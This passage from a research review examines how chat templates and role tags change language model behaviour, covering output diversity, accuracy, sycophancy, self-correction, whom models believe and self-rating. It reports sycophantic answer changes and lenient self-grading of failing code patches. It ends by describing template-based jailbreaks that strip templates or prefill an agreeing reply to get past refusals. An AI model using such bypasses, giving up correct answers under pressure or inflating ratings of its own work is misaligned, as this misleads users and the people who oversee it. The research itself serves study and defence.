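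This fits the low disclaimer rate of base models in Maczan's experiment, since a human consultant has no reason to mention being a language model. It also suggests that the header could evoke a helpful professional persona learned in pre-training, while the disclaimers come mostly from post-training. But Lu and colleagues never tested the models without the template, so their results do not show that the template moves a model along the axis.

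They do show that the template can't keep a model's position fixed. With the template unchanged, the models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about code or editing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position. Requests for the model to reflect on its own processes were among the messages that moved it furthest from the Assistant end. Maczan's self-reference prompts are requests of this type, so the template's effect on them may not be typical of its effect on other prompts.

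Many behaviours seem to depend on this position. When Lu and colleagues kept the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a set level on the axis, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a character, and scored no lower on tests of ability.

### Why templates sometimes lower accuracy

Several comparisons found that the template made models worse at answering questions, though it should help if all it did was make a model more like an assistant. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model skips or repeats some of its layers, and checked in an appendix whether to use chat templates. They gave six instruct models the same 200 mathematics questions with and without the template. Each prompt included one worked example and an instruction to write only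 the final answer, in a box.

| Model, largest loss first | Correct with template | Correct without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.0% |

All six models did worse with the template, but they probably didn't get worse at mathematics. The software stopped every answer after 50 tokens and marked it wrong if no boxed answer had appeared. A model that starts by explaining its reasoning, as chat models often do, reaches the limit before it answers. Qwen3-32B, which lost the most, did very well inside its template when Westerhoff and colleagues presented the worked example as an earlier turn of the conversation, with slightly different instructions. With that prompt, it got 51.4% right on a larger set of 10,000 questions,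 compared with 34.8% for the original prompt without the template. The earlier turn showed the model that it should reply with only a boxed answer.

The length limit also complicates an older result that base models are better at using retrieved documents. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) gave models a question and some Wikipedia passages, and told them to extract the answer or reply "NO-RES" if the passages didn't contain it. With five retrieved passages, the base Llama 2 7B answered 30.2% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly. The chat version scored 19.2% without its template and 0.5% with it. On the TriviaQA dataset, the corresponding scores were 61.2%, 46.1% and 18.1%.

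Answers were limited to 15 tokens on Natural Questions and 50 on TriviaQA. In one example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the chat model with its template begins its answer "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which would use more than half of a 15-token limit. The model also names the wrong actor in that example, so length isn't the whole explanation. A model that replies "NO-RES" more readily will also lose accuracy, even if that caution makes it more trustworthy.

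*The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested the length limit directly while revisiting a claim that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt can improve a model's answers. Without the template, one model's accuracy rose from 14.6% with no documents in the prompt to 67.9% with fourteen. With the template, it fell from 67.5% to 35.2%. Allowing longer answers as well made the results much steadier. Llama 3, for instance, then scored 77.7% with no documents and 80.8% with fourteen. Much of the apparent change in how models use documents was a change in how they phrase their answers.

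### Comparisons with all four conditions

Two studies from 2026 run base models inside the template too, and both avoid the length problem by reading the probabilities of the possible answers instead of letting the model write. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) asked whether models predict what people do or what they ought to do. They tested 120 pairs of base and instruct models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. For each decision, they compared the person's choice with the probabilities that a model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject".

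Base models predicted people's choices better than instruct models in 213 of 235 comparisons, or 9.7 to 1, when the base models read plain text and the instruct models read their templates. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both read plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both read the template. Instruct models did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people's choices are closer to what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage comes from their weights, not the format.

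The base models keep a clear advantage in either format, which supports that conclusion. But matching the formats roughly halves the ratio, so the format may matter as well. The template may make both kinds of model somewhat worse at predicting people. Or the ratio may change because the three ratios cover different sets of models. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the words for the available choices, and that probability can depend on the format.

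Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer because someone suggests a wrong one. They ran 13 models from five families, each with and without a chat template, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". For a correct answer a and a suggested wrong answer b, a model's lead is

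lead = log p(a) − log p(b)

The push is how much the claim reduces the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, so the wrong answer can overtake the correct one only if the push is larger than the lead. A model may change its answer less often either because claims reduce the lead less or because the lead was larger to begin with.

Claims in the prompt already swayed base models, and the template changed each claim's average effect on them little, by at most 1.3 units. Every instruct model still responded to claims without the template. The template's effect on the correct answer's lead over the suggested one depended on the model family. Instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families had about the same lead in both formats, so post-training had built that lead into the weights. Mistral's instruct model had a lead of 5 to 8 units in plain text and 14 to 16 in its template,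 which is at least a 400-fold increase in the odds.

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when the user objects to the model's answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, even with the template, while instruct models often dropped theirs. The template alone therefore doesn't make a model drop its answer. The researchers didn't run this test without the template, so we don't know whether instruct models would do the same there.

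Even results from all four conditions can't show whether a model has learned to respond to the template's tokens in a certain way or has learned what the tokens are evidence of. If the template changes the behavior of an instruct model but not its base model, post-training could have taught either one. If it changes the behavior of both, pre-training could have taught either one, particularly where the data contained chatbot transcripts.

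A smaller test by Yao and colleagues comes closer to separating the two accounts. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 the same questions with and without plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. Without the labels, the model gave more weight to "I think the answer is B" than to a professor's opinion, but adding them reversed this. One explanation is that "I" in unlabelled text refers to the writer, who also goes on to fill in the answer, while the labels make "I" a user whose question someone else has to answer.

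## Removing parts of the template one at a time

Removing a whole template takes away its special tokens, role names, turn boundaries and sometimes a system message all at once. A ladder design removes them in steps, so a change in behaviour at one step points to what that step removed. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) used a ladder to study output diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The table shows the Llama versions of their four prompt forms.

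| Prompt form | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Full template | begin-of-text token, user tag | end-of-turn token, assistant header |
| Look-alike | invented markers and the word "user" | invented markers and the word "assistant" |
| Plain labels | "user:" | "assistant:" |
| Bare instruction | nothing | nothing |

### How much the template narrows the output

The main experiment used only the full template and the bare instruction, on five instruct models and nine tasks. In six of the tasks, the models answered questions, wrote a sentence from given words or continued a story, giving ten answers to each of 512 prompts. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers, e, that represents the meaning of the whole text. The diversity score is

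D = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers to a prompt, then over all prompts.

If every answer to a prompt has the same meaning, the score is close to 0. For the other three tasks, each model wrote 1,024 answers to open requests for news, travel destinations or books. GPT-4o labelled each answer with its topic, place or title. The score was the entropy of these labels, −Σ P(label) log P(label), which grows as the answers spread over more labels. The table shows one task of each kind, travel and ROCStory, which asks the model to continue a short story.

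| Model | ROCStory, template | ROCStory, bare | Travel, template | Travel, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.65 | 3.23 |

With natural logarithms, Llama's travel scores correspond to choosing evenly among about 4 destinations with the template and about 12 without it. (Yun and colleagues' formula also divides the entropy by its maximum, which would keep every score at or below 1. Many of their scores are higher, so they seem to have left that step out.)

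The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama on writing a sentence from given words, Tülu on travel, and Qwen on news and books. In those four, the template's score was at most about 10% higher.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, increased diversity less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the request raised the news score from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 of the bare instruction. The ROCStory score rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, and the book score fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

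Yun and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its answers to 128 instructions. The entropy was lower with the template, especially in the earliest tokens. One likely reason is that the template makes clear what kind of text comes next. Without the template, a model might follow an instruction with an answer, a title or another instruction, and this alone raises the entropy.

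The table does not support their abstract's stronger claim that the presence of structural tokens is the main influence on diversity. Tülu with its template was as varied on ROCStory as Llama without one, so differences in training matter at least as much. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked a similar score through the training of Olmo 3 and found that it fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 in the finished models. They also removed one part of the format, the reasoning phase, by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy dropped on the harder tasks, but diversity did not recover. They conclude that the loss is in the weights and that changes at inference time can't undo it, but the second claim is too broad because they left the rest of the chat template in place.

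### What the look-alikes rule out

Yun and colleagues tested each version of the prompt on three models and three tasks. The bare instruction gave the most varied answers, followed by plain labels. Replacing the template's special tokens with invented markers gave only modestly more variety than the full template.

The look-alikes contain no special tokens, yet diversity didn't jump to the level of the bare instruction. This counts against the narrowest form of the direct-trigger account, in which the special tokens themselves trigger the response. Two explanations remain. Training may have produced a trigger that generalises to anything laid out like a dialogue, or the model may represent the input as a chat, with special tokens, labels and layout all serving as evidence. The ladder can't distinguish between them because both predict that a weaker resemblance to a chat will have a weaker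 effect.

The look-alikes are also more meaningful than the term "meaningless tokens" suggests. Llama's keeps the words "user" and "assistant", and Tülu's has "user" and "bot". Qwen's abbreviates the role names but keeps a system message that tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. Some of the narrowing could come from habits the model has learned for role words, or from the model following the system message. A better look-alike would omit the role words, and another control could arrange the same invented markers like the header of a data file. If the narrowing depends on a dialogue layout, the data-file version should not produce it.

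The comparison also didn't include a base model. Even without chat training, a model may write more uniform text after "assistant:" than after a lone sentence, because dialogue replies are a narrower kind of text.

### What individual parts contribute

In an experiment on misspelling, the boundary between prompt and answer mattered more than the tokens that mark it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models prompts split into single characters, which the models treated as misspelled text. Base models continued with nonsense such as "haviin gauests", while instruct models replied fluently. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times with different formats and tested each version in its own format. They scored spelling as the share of output words found in a list of 10,000 common English words.

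With the chat template the score was 0.79, and with plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels the model stayed fluent too. With no template it was 0.07. In another version, the researchers cut ordinary answers in two and put the chat template around the halves, so that the "user" and the "assistant" were really one writer. That model scored only 0.18. A boundary therefore helps when training has shown that different writers stand on either side of it. A model that treats the prompt as someone else's text has no reason to copy its mistakes. (A learned rule to write fluently after any boundary would explain the scores as well.)

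The assistant header makes the model begin a new message. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) tested this with a prompt that ends in "tool:", where the next token should start a tool's name. Inside a chat template, models tended to write "tool:" again and then justify their choice. In all six comparisons, the first token began a tool's name less often with the template than without it.

Changing the role name in that header from assistant to user does not reliably make a model respond as a user would. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) let 11 open models answer a question, then gave them a user header instead of ending the conversation. A language model judged whether the text that followed was a genuine reaction to the answer. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B never produced a genuine reaction when it always picked the most probable token, and did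 so 22% of the time at a temperature of 1. The failures included repeating the original question and continuing as the assistant. Prompt masking during fine-tuning may be responsible. The content of the conversation also mattered. When the researchers cut the end off an answer, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer" as the user.

Templates from another model family can fail altogether. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with a plain-text format. Its average confidence was 0.656 on three variants of that format and 0.347 on ChatML and two other foreign chat templates, whose markers are not special tokens in its tokenizer. The paper concludes that the model treats these markers as noise and not as signs of a turn. The larger models on Yun and colleagues' ladder seem to have recognised unfamiliar markers as a chat, though their low diversity is a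 different measurement from Manacá's low confidence. Few other experiments separate the parts of a template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed boundary tokens and role tags in turn and found no single component that fully explained a loss of safety.

### Lost information or disruption

The problem with all these experiments is that removing tokens takes away the information they carried and also produces an input unlike anything in the model's training. The output may change because the model lacks that information or because the unfamiliar input disrupts it.

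Removing the begin-of-text token can be very disruptive, even though it is the same in every input and so tells the model nothing about the text that follows. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that small models trained with this token always in first place had a loss of 2.69, which rose to 7.56 when the token was removed at test time. This means that the probability of the correct next token typically fell more than a hundredfold. Many attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) attend to this token when their output isn't needed, and removing it took away that default target. Models trained without the token used whatever came first instead and did just as well. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) likewise found little difference in test scores between models pre-trained with and without it.

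In the Llama prompts that Yun and colleagues printed, only the full template includes the begin-of-text token. The bare prompts may have had it too, because tokenizers often add it automatically. Either way, an experiment that removes parts of the template one at a time should keep this token at every step.

Removing a tag can also mislead the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which leaves a model without information, from spoofing, which gives it false information. Suppose a classifier depends on one component to choose between two labels. If that component is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If the component instead receives its value from an input with the opposite label, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. Similarly, removing a user tag might leave a chat model without information about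 who is speaking, or it might give the model strong evidence that the text is from a web page.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, found signs of such a change of genre. They gave 16 models short openings such as "Let's think step by step." Inside the template, models often asked what the user wanted to think through. Without it, they wrote stories, exam questions and code, and more than half of the gpt-oss models' output was programming or mathematics. In a separate test, 14 models wrote metaphors about time. Nearly all the metaphors written with the template involved a river or a weaver, while those written without it also compared time to a mirror, a currency or a shadow.

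However, Kwon and Zou found long runs of repeated phrases in 6.8% of their template-free samples, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. A diversity score can count broken or irrelevant text as variety, and it also counts wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss of diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. The rest of the loss came from the models making fewer mistakes.

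### Controls that help

One remedy is to keep every condition on the same task. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) started each answer with the first 20 tokens of a story written by a person, so that both base and instruct models would write stories. The instruct models' stories were less varied than the base models' even without the template, and the template reduced variety further in all five model families, except on one measure of word sequences in Llama 3.1 8B. The wording around the story differed slightly ("Write a story" in the template, "The story is as follows:" outside it), but drifting off the task can't explain much of this result.

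Another remedy is to train on the altered input. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, did this for changes to the earlier part of a text. They trained one model on full context, one on altered context and one without the extra context, and computed

share of information lost = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full),

where each L is the loss of a model tested on the kind of input it was trained on. Shuffling the words within groups of three removed only 14% of the usable information for the next 256 tokens. Since each model knows its own kind of input, unfamiliarity cannot inflate that figure.

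Yun and colleagues made a comparison of this type, although they did not present it as a control, when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same instruction data with and without a chat template. The table gives the diversity scores on three tasks and the accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test.

| Trained with | Tested with | ROCStory | WritingPrompts | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
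| template | template | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 39% |
| template | bare instruction | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 24% |
| bare instruction | bare instruction | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 44% |

The model trained with the template lost much of its accuracy on bare instructions, but the model trained on bare instructions did best of all, so the loss came from the mismatch between training and test formats rather than from the missing template. The effect on diversity varied by task. On ROCStory, training on bare instructions kept only about a third of the gain that removing the template had produced, so most of that gain may have been disruption from the mismatch. On WritingPrompts, another story task, it kept about four-fifths, and on Natural Questions diversity rose further. On travel and books, unlike in the main experiment, removing the template made the trained model's output less varied (travel fell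 from 4.21 to 3.54). Some of the remaining variety may come from models continuing the instruction instead of answering it, because nothing marks where a bare instruction ends.

Retraining shows what information a format can supply, but it produces a different model from the one we wanted to explain. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training a single model on both complete inputs and inputs with most tokens removed. Similarly, a chat model could be trained with tags randomly missing, so that the partial templates tested at each step resemble its training data.

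In a trained model, an experimenter can leave the template tokens in place and block attention to them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, using classification prompts with worked examples, where the template consists of words such as "Article:" and "Answer:". When Llama 2 7B could attend only to the instruction and the examples' labels, its average accuracy was 36.0%. Restoring attention to the examples' content words added 1.9 points, and restoring attention to the template words added 31.3. The template words had already gathered information from the content around them, so deleting a template token can remove information the model stores there as well as the token itself.

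Replacing a tag's activations with those from another conversation keeps the model closer to its usual activations than setting them to zero does. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that such replacements preserve whatever the two inputs have in common. Activations from another user tag would still mark the speaker as a user, so an experiment on roles has to use activations from a tag with a different role.

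## Putting the same words under a different role

When an experimenter removes a tag, the model may change its answer because it has lost information or because the input looks strange. Relabelling avoids much of this problem. The experimenter keeps a passage word for word and moves it from one role to another, say from the user to a tool, so every version of the prompt is still a complete conversation in the model's own template. Relabelling also tests whether it matters which tag is there, rather than just whether tags matter at all.

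Some relabelled prompts are less natural than others, however, since users seldom send a bare line of arithmetic. Some templates also can't express the change. Gemma 3's template, for example, drops tool messages and turns system messages into user messages.

### Pointing out an error

Language models often fail to correct errors in their own reasoning that they would correct in someone else's text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by attributing identical errors either to the model or to the user, and reported this "blind spot" at 64.5% across 14 models without a reasoning phase.

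*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more roles. Each model first worked through a problem. The researchers then inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", as a new block of the model's reasoning and let the model continue for two turns. For each of 12 combinations of model and task, they kept 30 problems on which the model did not point out the error. Finally, they asked the model to check its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

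In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the others, the prompt also contained an exact copy of it as a user message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message between tags containing the word "memory". A further condition added "Wait," before the user's copy, but this did better than the plain copy in only 2 of the 12 settings. The table covers 8 of the 12 settings and shows how often models explicitly said the claim was wrong.

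| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool result | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, logic | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
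| Qwen3 30B with reasoning, mathematics | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, mathematics | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one external role produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 settings, or 9 after correcting for the number of comparisons. The often-quoted range of 23 to 93 points is for the best role in each of those 10 settings, not a typical role. Effects were weaker in reasoning models. Only the memory block helped Qwen3 30B, and none of gpt-oss-20B's gains was significant. In a separate check with 10 to 13 trials per condition, DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, even when it appeared in the model's own reasoning. Baselines this high leave little room for improvement, so they don't show that roles have no effect on reasoning models.

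The baseline prompt contains the claim once and the other prompts contain it twice, so some of the gain could come from repetition. Comparisons among the external roles are safer, and they still show large differences. Llama named the mathematical error in 60% of cases when the second copy came from a user and in 3% when it came from a calculator. Its final answer was still correct in 87% of the calculator cases, its highest rate in any condition, so it usually worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, rather than trusting the calculator.

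### Boundary, role or word

Using Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics, Chen and colleagues tested repetition directly and varied how they marked off the claim. The table combines several of their experiments.

| Presentation of the claim | Error named |
|---|---|
| Once, in the model's own reasoning | 17% |
| Twice, both times in the model's own reasoning | 23% |
| Bare brackets | 33% |
| After the word "NOTE:" | 37% |
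| Between simple tags, no role | 40% |
| System message, tags with a nonsense word | 30% |
| System message, tags with the word "note" | 50% |
| System message, tags with the word "retrieved" | 63% |
| System message, tags with the word "memory" | 70% |

Repetition alone added only 7 points, which was not significant. Marking off the claim without giving it a role added 17 to 23 points, and putting it in the memory block added another 30. Chen and colleagues credit this last gain to the role tag, but the memory block introduces both the system role and the word "memory". When the tags contained a nonsense word instead, the system message did no better than bare brackets. Most of the last gain therefore comes from the word "memory", which isn't part of the chat template.

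The related words "retrieved", "context", "reference" and "note" all scored between 50% and 63%, and none differed significantly from "memory". Different tokens with similar meanings had similar effects, which is the pattern a substitution test is designed to detect. This is only mild support for the represented-situation account, because with 30 problems per condition, differences of 20 points could still be chance.

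The score measures how often a model names the error, regardless of whether its final answer is correct. When the claim appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen2.5 and Llama named the error in 17% and 0% of the mathematics problems but still gave the right final answer in 77% and 70%. No external role changed final accuracy significantly. Relabelling mostly affected whether the model mentioned the error, which is useful when someone needs to know about it.

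Chen and colleagues call what the model lacks "addressability". The model can reply to a message from another source ("the memory says X; that is incorrect"), but it has little practice in replying to its own reasoning. Warning Qwen2.5 that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help, and the best of three such prompts reached 23%.

Tsui traces the problem to training data with few examples of a model correcting itself. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76%, and appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89% without any training. Changing the role is therefore not the only way to elicit a correction. The large effect of a single word fits the direct-trigger account, although "Wait" is also good evidence that a correction comes next.

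The effect of a role also depends on what the prompt says about it. When Chen and colleagues planted wrong claims in problems that the models had already solved, the models adopted a claim from another role as their final answer at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the models to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised this to 70% for Qwen2.5.

### Whom the model believes

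In these experiments the model could check the claim. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the user and the assistant assign different values to the same thing, and no fact outside the conversation settles which is right. For example, the user might say that a cup is red and the assistant that it is blue, and the model then has to give the cup's colour. A second set of conversations used abstract symbols instead of objects. The researchers balanced the order of the two statements. The table gives the share of answers that matched each side; the rest matched neither.

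| Model | Colour: user / assistant | Symbol: user / assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54% / 46% | 37% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 97% / 3% | 76% / 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 70% / 30% | 58% / 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruct | 75% / 25% | 66% / 34% |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 56% / 44% | 36% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 93% / 7% | 75% / 17% |
| GPT-5 | 85% / 15% | 41% / 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 56% | 45% / 48% |

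In the version published in July 2026, Pan and colleagues conclude that most instruct models strongly favour the user, while base models and reasoning models are close to neutral. The Llama rows fit this well, but the Qwen rows fit it less well because the base model already favoured the user on colours and instruction tuning added only 5 points. Controlled fine-tuning gave clearer evidence about the cause. Training on human preferences between answers increased the bias towards the user, and training on written reasoning reduced it. The researchers could also train the bias in either direction, and the change carried over to debates about philosophy and policy.

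GPT-5 favoured the user's value for colours but slightly favoured the assistant's for symbols. A fixed habit of copying the user's value should apply to both. Perhaps the model treats the colour of a cup as something only the user can see, while neither speaker is better placed to know the value of an arbitrary symbol. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the bias towards the user should shrink when the conversation says that only the assistant can see the cup.

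Most models also favored whichever statement came later, so a test that always put the user last would have overstated how much they favor the user's statement. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured such effects for conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed. They tested 14 open models, most with reasoning both on and off, for 26 configurations in all. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. When each instruction had its own message, that rate was 20 to 61 percentage points lower. Moving text to a new role usually moves it to a new message as well, so part of an apparent role effect may come from the message boundary.

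Laddha and colleagues also compared a real system message with a user message that carried the same text, including the label "Operator policy for this deployment". Both came first in the conversation. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models in every configuration followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. This contradicts the usual assumption that models give system messages priority, but the templates also put tool descriptions in the system message, which could make an instruction there less prominent. In tasks about output format, order of steps and refusal, the gpt-oss models followed the instruction more often when it was in the system message, by 11 to 26 points. The Qwen models still followed it less often there across all task types. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages, so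 the priority of a role seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. Researchers can study this more directly by fine-tuning a model and then swapping instructions between the system and user messages.

### Judging its own work

Relabelling also changes how models rate finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and then rate how correct each patch was. The patch appeared either in a user message in a new conversation or in the assistant's previous turn. Test suites showed which patches worked. The probability that a working patch received a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 when the patch was in a user message, 0.92 when it was in the previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Putting patches in the assistant turn mainly raised the ratings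 of those that failed.

The assistant tag alone doesn't cause this leniency. When another model had written the patch, the probability stayed at 0.99 even with the patch in the assistant's turn. Telling the model that it had written a patch also had little effect. In a related test on insecure code, ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale when the stated author changed.

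Neither account easily explains both results. If the assistant tag directly triggered lenient ratings, it should have done so for any patch. If leniency depended on the model's estimate of who wrote the patch, an explicit statement of authorship should have changed that estimate. The model may rely on the tag together with its own writing style, and give little weight to what the prompt says about authorship. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh a tag. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models also failed to mention errors that the researchers had written and inserted, so this failure and the lenient ratings may have different causes.

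In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message. Only 7 of the models made this distinction by a margin of at least 10 points.

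The researchers then looked for the activations behind these answers. At each layer, they found eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They tested seven configurations of six models. Giving an assistant message the user version's values along these directions reduced the rate of "you" answers to at most 7% in every configuration. The reverse edit raised the rate for user messages in every configuration, though in some only slightly. Edits along random directions had much less effect, and the models still answered unrelated questions correctly at least 93% of the time.

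The same edits changed behaviour in a guessing game. In one message, the author claimed to have chosen the secret number. The model was not asked who wrote the message, but had to work out whether it should guess. In each of the nine combinations of configuration and prompt where the game worked as intended, at least one edit shifted the model's role in the predicted direction, and none shifted it the other way.

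This is a partial test of mediation, with some breadth because the same activations affected both a question about authorship and a decision that depended on it. It supports the idea that a few models represent who is speaking, though the experiment didn't check how much of the tag's effect on other behaviours depends on that representation. The role name may also not be the main cue. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left out this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the model still claimed 63% of its messages as its own. An experimenter who changes only the role field in a list of messages can therefore change other tokens without noticing.

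### Letting the model write the user's turn

All these experiments change the role of text that the model reads. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead changed the role in which the model writes, by putting a user header after the answer. If that header only meant "produce some text now", we would not expect the model to write as a person who had just read the answer.

The judge, the language model GPT-5.4 mini, looked for a response to something specific in the conversation, such as a request to clarify one step. It agreed with human reviewers in 90.5% of cases. The table shows results on grade-school mathematics for five of the eight Qwen3.5 models. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token.

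| Parameters | Correct answers | User reactions, temperature 0 | User reactions, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Accuracy more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, but user reactions showed no such trend. At the higher temperature, most of these models could produce a plausible reaction, though it was rarely their most probable output.

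When the Qwen models failed, they repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases. This is text a user would write, but at the wrong point in the conversation. The role name therefore seems to do more than prompt these models to answer, unless they were only copying what had followed the same header earlier. Giving the original question a different header would help distinguish these explanations. When the gpt-oss models failed, they restated the assistant's answer in 70.2% of cases, sometimes after opening their own reasoning channel, so the user header often had little effect on which role they seemed to be writing in. GLM-4.7's failures were most often plans for answering the question.

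Changing the conversation could make a model react when the header alone rarely did. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's reaction rate on the mathematics problems rose from 1% to 55%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero. On real conversations about health, even the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model reacted plausibly 36.7% of the time.

The researchers also fine-tuned this small model on several thousand examples of multi-turn collaboration, training it to predict only the assistant's messages. On a test of instruction following, its rate of plausible user reactions rose from 1% to 48%, although its accuracy in mathematics fell from 63% to 40%. A model can therefore get better at writing the user's messages without being trained on them, so prompt masking does not fully explain the earlier failures.

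When developers use language models to simulate customers or other users, the simulated users tend to be too cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, compared a model's activations when it took the user's and the assistant's perspective on the same dialogue. Steering the model along this difference made its output more like a user's, but could also exaggerate user-like behaviour and override the profile of the particular user it was meant to play. The models therefore contained a usable distinction between user and assistant that role-playing instructions had not fully brought out.

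## When safety behaviour fails because the template is changed or imitated

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks reword the request, but some keep the wording and change the template around it. Jailbreaks that change the template help test whether refusal depends on particular tokens.

### Missing and foreign templates

In *ChatBug* (2024), Jiang, Xu and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to eight chat models. They could change the format on five of the models, so on those they removed every template token or substituted another model's template. On all eight, they also kept the template intact and placed a short, affirmative opening in the assistant's field, so that the model had to continue an answer that had already agreed to help.

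One of their measures counts an attack as successful when the answer contains no refusal phrase. The figures shown here for the five models are the share of answers that did contain one, calculated as 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Model | Own template | Vicuna's template | ChatML | No template | Own template, opening supplied |
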